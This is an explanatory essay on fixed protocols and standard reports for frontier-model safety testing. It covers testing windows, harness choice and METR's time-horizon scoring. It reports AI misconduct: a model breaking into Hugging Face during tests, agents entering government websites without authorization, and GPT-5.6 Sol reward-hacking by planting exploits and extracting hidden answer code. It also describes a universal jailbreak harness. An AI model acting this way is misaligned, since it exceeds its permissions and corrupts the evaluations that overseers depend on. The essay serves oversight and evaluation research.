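# Developer objections to fixed protocols and standard reports for frontier model testing

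## Fixed protocols, standard reports and the five objections

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, but definitions differ. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes outside audits of the leading companies, includes any model or system no more than a year behind the state of the art. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, includes any model that outperforms all models that have been in wide use for at least twelve months. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind test these models for dangerous abilities before release and publish some of their findings. They still largely decide for themselves how to plan the tests and what to publish.

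Outside researchers, legislators and some evaluators want to narrow that choice with fixed protocols and standard reports. A fixed protocol is a test plan that the testers write before they know the results. It states the tasks, the settings, the scoring rules and what each result would mean. A standard report must answer the same list of questions whoever writes it. Developers and their trade bodies have raised five objections, and judging them takes some knowledge of how the testing works.

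### How developers test a frontier model

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help cause severe harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The test usually starts from a policy that names the abilities the developer is worried about. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that tests frontier models, counted twelve companies with such a policy in December 2025. Nine of them set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which the developer promises stronger protections. In the OpenAI policy that METR excerpted, a model crosses the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives people with only basic training meaningful help in making a known threat.

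Developers change these texts. Anthropic (2026) replaced its policy in February. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its own after one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

Testing tends to start with quick tests. Meta and G42, an Emirati AI company, both describe following these with deeper study if they cannot rule out the ability being tested. The deeper study can be laborious. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic ran trials of how much the model helped novices and also tested it on parts of the work of acquiring a pathogen. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes a group of internal safety leaders who review the findings and advise the company's leadership, which makes the final decision.

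How strong a model looks depends a good deal on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out its best performance. Much of that effort goes into the harness, the software around the model during a test, such as its tools, memory, prompts and retries. A model may fail a task when it answers once in a chat window but finish it when it can run code, keep notes and try again. Developers also switch off the model's refusals of dangerous requests, since a refusal hides whether the model could have done what was asked. OpenAI's policy treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do, because someone may later find a better method.

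Scores can also overstate a model's ability. In reward hacking, a model gets a high score by a shortcut instead of doing the task, for instance by finding an answer file that a tester left on the machine by mistake. Testers who don't read through the apparent successes will count these shortcuts as ability. One widely used score is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes on the tasks that a model completes at a stated success rate. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

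The developer's own staff do much of this work, and outside bodies do some of it, including METR, the research group Apollo Research and the UK government's AI Security Institute. What outsiders can learn depends on the access the developer gives them. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds. With black-box access, the evaluator can send the model prompts and read its output. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to its next words. White-box access covers the whole model, including the means to retrain it. Time with the model also varies, from no access before release to more than 20 working days. The closest arrangement is an embedded evaluator, an outside tester who works inside the developer with access to nonpublic information.

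Developers tell the public about a model's tests in a model report, also called a system card or model card. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports on frontier systems, some by developers and some by outside testers, from 0 to 2 on how fully they covered each of several topics. The reports averaged 1.25 on what the test covered and 1.15 on how the testers ran it, but only 0.35 on the testers' access and resources and 0.15 on matters like how the developer chose the testers and who paid. None stated the conditions under which its findings would go out of date. The sample ends in February 2025, so it describes older practice. The scores measure only what the reports disclosed, so a bad test would score well if it were fully described.

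### One invented test, planned and reported

Academic work on AI already uses fixed protocols, and a protocol can be fixed before the models it will test exist. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) studied p-hacking, the practice of trying many analyses until one gives the wanted answer. It tried 11 configurations on 14 existing models. On 25 March 2026 it registered its datasets, settings, exclusion rules and thresholds, along with a rule for which future models would count. It then tested the six qualifying models that companies released afterwards. The plan could not have been tailored to those six models, because they did not exist when it was registered.

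A plan does not have to be perfect the first time, because a fixed protocol can be changed by an amendment, which is dated and explained. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), a study of the damage that AI agents do, includes something close to an amendment. Its team froze the harness, the tasks and the scoring before contacting any of the models it had set aside for the real test, and a second version of the plan listed five gaps in the first. The team later ran two frontier models, but labelled those runs exploratory and kept them out of its main totals, as the plan required.

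Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new model could break into a company's network on its own. The testers write their plan on 1 March, before the first run. On 9 March they discover the harness has been losing the model's notes on long tasks. They repair it, write an amendment that gives the date, the fault and the repair, and run everything again.

| | Fixed protocol, 1 March | Standard report, on release day |
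|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 40 simulated break-ins, each described in full | The number and kinds of task, with one harmless sample |
| Model and harness | A version that almost never refuses; a terminal, a notes file, three attempts per task | The same, plus the amendment of 9 March |
| Scoring | A task counts if the model copies a marked file off the server without exploiting a fault in the simulation | 7 solved before the repair; 12 apparent successes after it, of which reviewers struck out 3 |
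| Meaning of the result | 10 or more: release waits for stronger safeguards. 5 to 9: experts probe further. Under 5: release goes ahead | 9 solved; experts probed further; what they concluded |
| Details to withhold | The software flaws that the tasks rely on | A note that the flaws are missing, and who has seen them |

The same model has now scored 7, 12 and 9, and the threshold for delaying release is 10. Without a plan, a developer could defend any of the three scores, or raise the threshold to 15 on release day. The plan settles which score counts and what the threshold is before anyone knows which choice will be inconvenient, and the amendment lets the testers fix a real fault without quietly changing anything else.

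A fixed protocol sets out the plan for a test, and a standard report lets outsiders see that the developer followed it. A developer could follow a protocol faithfully without disclosing it, or fill in a standard report about a test it improvised entirely. An objection to disclosure is therefore not in itself an objection to planning, and this distinction matters for nearly every argument that follows.

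Four terms help explain the last row of the table. An information hazard is a risk created by spreading true information, such as a working method of attack. Redaction is removing particular details from a report before publication. Private filing is giving the full text to a regulator or another trusted body instead of the public. An attestation is a public statement in which an independent body confirms that it has seen the withheld details and says what it concludes from them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard report for chemical and biological tests, recommends attestations for the items most likely to be hazardous.

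Some proposals link the plan to the report. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) is a reporting checklist that includes an item on whether a publicly verifiable plan existed before anyone built the test. Outside researchers have also begun to grade developers on their plans. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company 25% for third-party vetting of its protocols because the company sought outside input only "as deemed appropriate".

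### The five objections

1. Speed. Releases come so quickly that a test planned and run in full may finish too late to matter. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that its studies of biological risk take long enough that more powerful models are available by the time they end.
2. Changing methods. A plan fixed today may measure tomorrow's model badly. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) warns that a standardised harness can understate a model's ability if it leaves out features that help that model.
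3. Cost. Outside checking needs money and qualified people, and the people may not exist. CCIA and SIIA (2026), two trade associations of technology companies, told Massachusetts legislators that auditors of frontier models have no broadly recognised certification standards, and NetChoice (2026), a third, said much the same in Illinois.
4. Trade secrets. A full report may show competitors how a company builds its models. In July 2025 Kent Walker, president of global affairs at Google's parent company Alphabet, complained of European "requirements that expose trade secrets", as Euronews (2025) reported.
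5. Hazardous details. A report that describes a dangerous test precisely may teach someone to do the dangerous thing. Anthropic lists public safety among its reasons for redacting the risk reports it now publishes, next to intellectual property, privacy and legal compliance.

These statements have different targets, and not all of them are refusals. Anthropic's remark about slow studies comes from its explanation of why it changed its policy. OpenAI's warning about harnesses comes from a guide to good testing that also lists what outside evaluators should report: the claim under test, the tasks, the exact system, the budget, the elicitation methods and the checks for problems like reward hacking. That list covers most of a standard report, though OpenAI wrote it for outside testers and made disclosure "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns". The trade associations were arguing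 against compulsory audits, which demand more than a plan or a report. Walker criticized the European code while announcing that Google would sign it. In September 2026, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, OpenAI supported the independent audits in a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, without endorsing the whole bill.

### Four questions for each case

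Because the objections come mixed up with other business, each case in the following sections has to answer the same four questions.

An objection may apply to only part of the plan or report. In the invented test, publishing the software flaws would be dangerous, but that is a reason to withhold only that row of the table, not the pass mark of 10 or the fact that reviewers struck out three successes. The objection that methods change is also narrower than it first seems. OpenAI's guide calls for the strongest credible harness when the claim is about what a model can do at its best, and for fixed tasks, scoring and budget when the claim is that one model outperforms another.

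A published attack method could hurt people who have never heard of the developer, while a leaked design choice hurts the developer and helps its rivals. Both are real harms, but a legislator has much less reason to protect the public from the second. Other harms come from giving evaluators access to the model, and a shorter report would not prevent them. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator with grey-box access might work out a model's size from its word probabilities, or carry know-how from one company to the next. Standard reports can also burden evaluators as well as developers. Staufer and colleagues, who favour such reports, concede that filling them in takes time that small evaluators may not have.

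One test of an objection is whether a narrower remedy would remove the harm, and whether the developer accepted that remedy when offered it. The main remedies are redaction, private filing and amendment, each of which addresses a particular complaint and leaves the rest of the plan or report in place. Anthropic's current policy includes versions of the first two. The company publishes risk reports with some redactions and, in certain circumstances, requires review by outsiders who see the text with few or no redactions. In February 2026 it said that its models did not yet require this review, though it was running pilots. A developer that rejects such a remedy should explain what harm would remain. Some harm may well remain, since the position and length of a redacted passage can reveal a secret and a regulator's files can leak. But if the developer doesn't explain it, the objection loses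 most of its force, at least for that part of the report.

An objection is more credible when the developer acts on the same concern even where disclosure would suit it, for example by withholding a hazardous result that would have made the model look impressive. If a company calls its harness a trade secret in the model report but describes the same harness in a launch post to explain a record score, its claim of secrecy is hard to believe. The comparison is only fair where the details are the same, since a launch post may reveal much less than a full report would.

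None of the four questions concerns the company's motives, because outsiders cannot observe them, and people inside a company may disagree about them or not know their own. The verdicts in each case therefore concern the argument a developer gave and what it then did. An objection can be both sound and convenient. For example, a developer that leaves a dangerous procedure out of its report may be protecting the public and also avoiding awkward questions about a weak test. The procedure is no less dangerous because the omission is convenient, so in such a case it is useful to find out whether anyone independent was able to read the missing page.

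## How much testing time release deadlines leave

The speed objection arises because the version that the public will use exists only for a short time before launch. Until then, the developer is still training the model and adjusting its safeguards, sometimes in response to what testers have just found. Testers who start early examine a checkpoint, a version saved partway through development, which may behave differently from the launched model. If they wait for the finished version, they may get only a few days with it. A protocol fixed two months ahead would then either be written for a different version of the model or require more time than testers have.

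Charnock and colleagues want outside testers to have more time, but they concede that a model can change so much in the 20 business days before release that the version evaluators tested no longer matches the one the developer deploys.

Safeguards can change even later than the model. Before OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, experts at the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak in six hours. A universal jailbreak is a single method that gets past the safeguards for many kinds of dangerous request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its outside testers had confirmed the fix. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute could not verify the final configuration.

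Testers could check that repair only after OpenAI made it, but a plan can state in advance what they will do after any repair. For example, they could try the known jailbreak again and then spend a set number of hours looking for new ones. The first search took six hours, so a second of the same length would have added little to the schedule, provided the institute had the finished configuration and staff free to test it.

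### How long outside testers had

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests. Eight people, some of them OpenAI staff and some outside testers, said they got "just days" for evaluations that normally take several months, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025). GPT-4 had been tested for six months. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes one current tester as saying, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less".

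OpenAI had committed to special tests for misuse such as making biological weapons. These tests need custom datasets, outside experts and fine-tuning (further training on chosen material). According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, OpenAI had run them only on older, less capable models. Its safety report on o3-mini gave a fine-tuning result for the earlier GPT-4o but none for newer models.

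OpenAI replied that automated tests had made testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said that no standard required steps like fine-tuning, and that it followed best practice and documented what it did. It answered the criticism that it tested checkpoints rather than final models by saying the two were nearly identical.

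Automation is a fair answer to the speed objection for tests that a computer can score, but much less so for fine-tuning and expert review. If checkpoints are nearly identical to the finished models, outsiders can start testing weeks before launch, which removes the main premise of the speed objection. Otherwise, a developer that relies on checkpoint tests needs some further check on the final version before release.

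The table below shows how testing windows varied between models. The figures come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which miclchen compiled from published reports, using an AI model for the research and checking only some entries by hand. The list leaves out models with no disclosed testing duration, so it may not be typical. The last column converts the disclosed periods into approximate working days.

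| Model and launch | Outside tester | Time disclosed | Working days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days, with an earlier checkpoint | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Most of the work in one week | 5 |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days in OpenAI's report, three weeks in METR's | 11 to 15 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Access 7 days before launch | 5 |
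| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days | 3 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio, which tests models on biology | 8 days | 6 |

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, gives the same figure for substantially new systems. No test in the table lasted that long. The GPT-5 test came closest. METR received its first checkpoint on 10 July 2025, 20 weekdays before the launch on 7 August, and finished its preliminary results on 1 August.

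The Financial Times reported that testers of o3 had only days, which fits poorly with METR's three weeks. The newspaper's sources may have been other testers with less access. METR's three weeks were still far short of GPT-4's six months.

According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with one to three weeks can try basic prompts, known attacks and public benchmarks, which tend to reveal only the obvious problems. They usually can't design a new test, adapt an old one, build special software for the model or rerun a test that failed. So a three-week evaluation that finds nothing is weak evidence that a dangerous ability is absent.

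Testers with too little time sometimes reach no finding. Apollo Research received one checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second on 26 January. It expected the experiments to take significant time to develop and declined to give a formal assessment. Anthropic disclosed this in its model report and launched the model on 5 February.

Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported in July 2026 that some testers were still getting days instead of weeks to test models. They often shared a single connection to the model with other testers, and a usage limit stopped them from running large tests in that time. A developer could get more testing done without delaying the launch by raising the limit.

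Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies give access voluntarily, so testers "have to stay on their good side". He attributed the short testing windows to this dependence. If he is right, testers lack time partly because they cannot insist on more, and changing the pace of releases would make little difference.

### Google's late model card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card, although it had promised at the White House in July 2023 to publish reports on the safety evaluations of all its major new models. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, found that the card was still missing on 9 April. A Google DeepMind spokesperson had told them a week earlier that the company had tested the model before release and that the documents were "forthcoming". Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released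 safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, reported that Google published the card on 16 April, about three weeks after the launch, and that an AI governance expert called it "meager".

According to Google, it had not run out of time for testing. If the tests ended before the launch, the company had the results on launch day and lacked only the document. Writing for publication takes time because lawyers and security staff have to read the text. A standard report helps with this because staff can answer most of its questions while the tests run and add the scores at the end.

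Google also set its own deadline for the fuller report. According to its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), a detailed technical report would appear once per model family, after the 2.5 series became generally available. The public could already use the model as a preview. Under a rule like this, a developer can postpone its main report by continuing to call a widely used product a preview. To prevent this, a standard report would need to be due on the day outsiders first get the model, whatever the developer calls the release.

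Nolan and Kahn noted that OpenAI had done the same as Google earlier in 2025, publishing the report for its Deep Research model weeks after releasing the model.

### Twenty business days out of thirty-five

Developers have a commercial reason to hurry. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, puts the median time a model spends at the top of its capability index at about seven weeks, or 35 business days. If a developer tested a finished model for 20 business days before launching it, while its rivals kept to their own dates, the test would use up 57% of the model's time in the lead and leave 15 business days.

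That loss falls mainly on a developer that waits alone. If every developer waited 20 days, every launch would come 20 days later and each model would still have its seven weeks at the top. So a company might refuse to wait voluntarily yet lose little under a rule that also bound its rivals. Rivals not covered by the rule would still gain, which is a serious problem for any one country's law.

A developer's other staff can also build the next model while the test runs, which the calculation ignores. Testing would then delay each launch without lengthening the gaps between launches. Those gaps are also not always short. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025 and Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, 73 days later. That interval had about 53 weekdays, including holidays, and the UK institute had Opus 4.6 for three of them. The institute could not have had all 53, because the finished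 model did not exist for most of that time, but it could have had more than three.

More recently, the gap between releases has been close to Epoch AI's median. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026 and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, according to techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary on the company. The releases were 48 days, or 34 weekdays, apart.

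A wait sets a developer back more if the developer also stops using the new model in its own research, because the model then can't help build its successor. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated the effect with a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a group that studies how fast AI may develop. When they assumed that a developer waits 60 days before using each new model to improve AI, superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, arrived 126 days later in total. The delay was small because researchers could continue with the previous model, which was only slightly worse. The result depends heavily on the forecasting model, but it suggests that repeated waits delay progress by less than their combined length.

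Not every release needs the full 20 days. AEF-1 applies its 20-day figure to substantially new systems, and Charnock and colleagues suggest that more basic access may be enough for a minor update. The burden therefore depends on how often the law requires a full test, and that is largely a question of cost.

### Writing, running and reading a test

Writing the plan takes little of the time before launch. The testers in the invented break-in test could have written theirs before the model existed, as the p-hacking researchers did. They could then reuse it for the next model after checking that the tasks had not leaked or become too easy.

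Testers spend most of the weeks before a launch running tests and interpreting the results. Once they have the new model, they have to connect the harness to it, work on elicitation, repair whatever breaks, and check successful runs for reward hacking, and none of this can be done earlier. A developer with little time can therefore fairly object to a long list of tests, but has a weak case against fixing the list early.

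An early plan can save time, because evaluators who reuse an agreed test don't have to design one in the three weeks they have. Charnock and colleagues also expect that common standards would shorten negotiations between companies and evaluators over the terms of each test.

Under deadline pressure, testers without a plan may also decide too late which results count. Suppose they plan to run a task ten times and a server fault ruins three of the runs. Everyone else is ready to launch, so instead of repeating the lost runs, they report five of the seven valid ones. If the model succeeded in four of the seven, its success rate was 57%, but the published figure could be 40%, 60% or 80%, depending on which two runs the testers leave out.

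A fixed protocol would require reporting all seven runs, with a short amendment about the fault. The margin of error would be about a fifth wider than with ten runs, but nobody could choose the score. Writing the amendment might take an hour, far less than repeating the runs.

If the checkpoint differs from the final model, the protocol could require the full test on the checkpoint and a small, fixed set of the same tasks on the launch version. If the two versions' scores on those tasks differed by more than a stated margin, the testers would repeat the full test on the launch version. The set should include some of the hardest tasks, because a new ability may appear only there. This is weaker than 20 days of testing the finished model, but much better than assuming the versions are alike.

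Planning helps less in a case like Apollo's, where the testers needed experiments they had not yet developed. The protocol could still specify what happens if a test is unfinished at launch time. The developer might have to delay the launch, release the model to fewer people, or launch on time and say plainly that the question is open. Anthropic did the last of these with Opus 4.6, but a plan would have settled the choice before the launch date was close.

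### Whether launch dates can move

The objection also assumes that the launch date is fixed, but Google delayed a launch in May 2025, weeks after the late model card. In its *Gemini 2.5* announcement, Google wrote that it was "taking extra time to conduct more frontier safety evaluations" and to consult safety experts before releasing Deep Think, a reasoning mode for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

OpenAI made larger changes to its schedule in 2026. After its models broke into Hugging Face in July, it paused for two weeks the part of its training that prepares its latest models for deployment, according to Axios's August report on the company's safety rules. In September it paused training of its most advanced models after its agents had gone beyond their instructions, for example by entering government websites without authorization. On 28 September it held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, according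 to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorized behaviour. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, as the Brazilian magazine Exame reported in *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). That was 50 days after the company held back GPT-6.1, enough time for a 20-day test and most of a second one. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its new safety requirements "slow the pace of model releases" and defended them as worth the delay.

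Those delays followed alarming behaviour, so a developer could answer that dates move only in an emergency. Anthropic's delay later that autumn is a better test of that answer. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei wrote that no incident had caused the delay, and that its main purposes were better alignment and better protection against theft of the model (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

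Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, and Amodei wrote of "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Earlier in the year, the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June. Amodei later estimated that Anthropic had probably lost a significant part of its several-month lead as a result.

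Companies do move deadlines, despite the drawbacks, when they decide the reason is good enough. These cases don't prove that a company can sustain a delay for every model, and most of the reasons concerned security or the model's behaviour. Only Google tied its delay directly to running more evaluations. But a developer that can put off training for six weeks to protect its model from theft cannot easily claim that four weeks for testing is impossible. It can still argue that testing isn't worth four weeks, but it has to explain why.

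Launch is also becoming a less important deadline. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any release. After the break-in, Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, argued that a smart model with bad aims would do harm during training or internal tests, according to Axios. If outside testing began that early, testers would no longer have to fit all their work into the last days before launch.

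OpenAI now requires a safety review before its employees can use a model outside research, and another before the model's public release. A version that employees can use for practical work is probably stable enough for outsiders to start testing, even if the company keeps adjusting it.

Anthropic also leaves time for testing, because for 14 days after training a model that advances the state of the art, it will not use the model for research that makes later models more capable. Safety work may continue during that time. The wait is 10 business days, half the European figure of 20. Amodei wants the law to make all frontier developers wait 60 to 90 days, which would be enough for two or three tests of 20 business days each.

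techtrenches.dev objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one, so outsiders can't tell how long the company really waited. The same doubt applies to any promise of testing time. A standard report could settle it cheaply by giving the date on which testers received each version, the date on which they finished and the date of the launch.

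## Changing test methods and METR's time horizons

Writing a protocol early saves time, but developers can object that it will no longer suit the model by the time the model is ready. A test written for chatbots in 2023 would make a 2026 model look harmless if the model is dangerous only when it has a terminal, a notes file and several hours to work.

In its May 2026 guide to outside evaluations, OpenAI objected that if a protocol names a harness that is too simple, testers can follow the protocol and still miss an ability the model has.

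### Three claims and their harnesses

OpenAI's guide says the right harness depends on the claim the test is meant to support, and it discusses three. It does not conclude that testers should leave the method open.

When testers want to know whether a model can do something at all, OpenAI recommends using the strongest credible setup, with the tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably have. The report should state the budget and explain why the setup fairly represents that user.

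A comparison between two models needs the same tasks, scoring and budget for both. Testers can use one shared harness or a small set of them, but OpenAI wants them to choose the set in advance. Building a custom harness for each model and task would draw out more ability, but OpenAI considers that impractical for now.

To support a claim that a model's safeguards hold, testers should use the kind of harness an attacker would build. After the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, its testers used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a harness that kept the jailbreak in place from turn to turn. They then applied it to all the malicious cyber requests that OpenAI had supplied. A test with simple prompts would have supported only a claim about attackers who use simple prompts. OpenAI adds that too large a budget can make a problem look likelier or more severe than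 it is.

Testers know which of these claims they are examining before they start, so they can write it into the plan. The complaint about standard harnesses therefore applies mainly to plans that name one harness and treat its score as the limit of what the model can do. A plan can instead call for the "strongest credible setup" before anyone knows which software will meet that standard, although somebody has to decide what is credible. If the developer decides after seeing the scores, it can use the result from a weak harness for the danger test and the result from a strong one for the launch post.

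### How far the setup moves a score

OpenAI's evidence comes mostly from cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model practises attacks. GPT-5.5 did better on these ranges when the harness used compaction, which preserves the information a model still needs as a session grows long. Testing without compaction would have understated what the model could do in a long attack.

The budget can also greatly affect scores. Testers usually cap the number of tokens (short pieces of text) that a model can read and write during a task. When the UK institute raised the cap on its own cyber range from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still improving at the higher cap. OpenAI says testers should report a score that is still rising at the cap as a lower bound. It also suggests giving the expected cost of a success, because a low success rate may not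 deter an attacker who can afford to keep trying. At $50 an attempt, for example, a model that succeeds one time in twenty costs its user about $1,000 per success.

The setup matters outside cyber tests too. OpenAI also cites CORE-Bench, a benchmark for AI agents, where switching the harness to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, changed both the measured performance and the cost. If a report gives such a score without naming the harness, readers can't tell how much the harness contributed to it.

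Specialised harnesses don't always help, though. METR normally uses two general-purpose harnesses, which it calls scaffolds. In ReAct, the model takes an action, looks at the result and acts again. In Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice, several others propose actions and several more rate the proposals. Triframe then carries out the top-rated action. Some readers doubted METR's results because companies have put so much work into their own coding tools, such as Claude Code and Codex.

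*Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (METR, 2026) compared those two harnesses with ReAct and Triframe. METR used bootstrapping, which resamples the results at random many times, to see how often each harness came out ahead. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Opus 4.5 also seemed to be still improving as it used up its 8 million tokens in Claude Code, so METR quadrupled the token budget, but the preliminary time horizon barely changed.

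The comparison covered only two models, and METR concedes that its versions of the commercial tools were unpolished. Those tools are also designed for a person to check in occasionally, while METR's tasks run unattended. GPT-5 sometimes finished by offering to do more work, though no user was present. These findings don't contradict the cyber results, since a method that makes no difference to software tasks may still matter in a long cyberattack. But they do mean that a developer who says a standard harness understates its model should show the gap by testing the model with both that harness and the one it prefers.

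OpenAI has partly adopted a minimum of this kind. It asks outside evaluators who test its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline through Codex, the interface many users will have. A plan can require a baseline like that and still let testers add something stronger.

A protocol can also specify how testers choose the harness. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes trying a new model first on a small development set of tasks, where staff choose the harness and repair failures unrelated to the model's ability. They then run a separate, larger set and check the results for reward hacking. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks. Because the development tasks don't count towards the score, staff can't choose a harness for its effect on the tasks that do.

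### GPT-5.6 Sol under three scoring rules

Leaving the method open also has a drawback, because a company can then choose its scoring rule after the test. The problem is easiest to see when a model cheats. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours. Reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, and without them the estimate fell to about 6 hours, according to OpenAI's guide. A company making that choice after the test could have cited the higher estimate to impress customers or the lower one to reassure a regulator.

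The problem was foreseeable by then, because METR had published a post about reward hacking on its tasks in June 2025. A year later, METR (2026) evaluated another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with ReAct. METR counts a model as cheating when it raises its score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. On one task, Sol put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a hidden test set. On another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

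The scoring of these attempts matters so much because of the way METR calculates a time horizon. It estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. In that curve, the chance $p$ that the model completes a task of length $t$ is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $h$ is the 50% time horizon (when $t$ equals $h$, $p$ is one half) and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

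Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a 16-hour task. It solves the task honestly twice, fails three times and cheats three times. The table compares the values of $h$ calculated from this one task with METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol. The calculations use a $\beta$ of 0.6, roughly the value that METR's published figures for Claude Opus 4.6 imply.

| Treatment of cheating | Invented task: success rate | Invented task: time horizon | GPT-5.6 Sol: time horizon (95% interval) |
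|---|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 2 of 8, or 25% | 2.6 hours | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) |
| Left out of the data | 2 of 5, or 40% | 8.1 hours | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) |
| Counts as success | 5 of 8, or 62.5% | 37 hours | Over 270 hours |

In the invented case, the estimate moves more than fourteenfold although everyone agrees on what happened in all eight attempts. Sol's estimate moved about 24-fold. A real fit uses many tasks, but the longest ones have the most effect on where the curve falls for a strong model, and METR has few of them. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data from several informative long tasks, which is why the upper end of that interval is 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

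Before METR tested Sol, it already had a rule that cheating counts as failure, and that rule determined which of the three figures was the standard one. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that 11.3 hours is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. Without the rule, people could have argued for 270 hours to make Sol look like a historic advance, or for 11.3 to make it look ordinary.

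The rule could not settle whether 11.3 hours is a good measure of Sol's ability. When a model cheats on a task, testers don't learn whether it could have done the work honestly. Counting the attempt as a failure assumes it could not, so a model that often cheats gets a lower time horizon than an equally able model that doesn't. That is acceptable for comparing how much honest work models can do, but bad for a danger test, because the worse-behaved model appears less dangerous. Extracting hidden source code also takes some skill, which should count in a test of hacking ability.

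Testers also have to use judgement before scoring starts, because they must notice the cheating and agree that it was cheating. METR's software flags some suspicious runs and staff flag others by hand, and several people then review them. A protocol can set how many reviewers must agree, but it can't list tricks that no model has tried yet. METR also believes that the prompts in the harness and the exact wording of a task affect how often a model cheats. Testers can settle the wording in advance and state which shortcuts are forbidden, but they may discover only during the test that a sentence was ambiguous.

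Changing the scoring rule can't make up for missing tasks either. METR says its current suite can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, and both of the larger estimates for Sol exceed that. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI progress, and concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. It also judged that the model did not reach the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's policy. This evidence was sensible to use, but METR had to rely on it because its main measurement had failed.

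A fuller plan would have specified beforehand what happens in that case. It could keep METR's rule for the headline figure and require the other two figures beside it. If the figures fell on different sides of a threshold in the developer's policy, the result would count as unresolved. The testers would then repair the affected tasks and run them again, and the developer would treat the model as over the threshold until then. Model reports tend to leave out conditions like this that would change the conclusion. METR published all three figures for Sol, so the plan would mainly add a rule for what to do when they fall on different sides of a threshold.

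### How METR revised its own method

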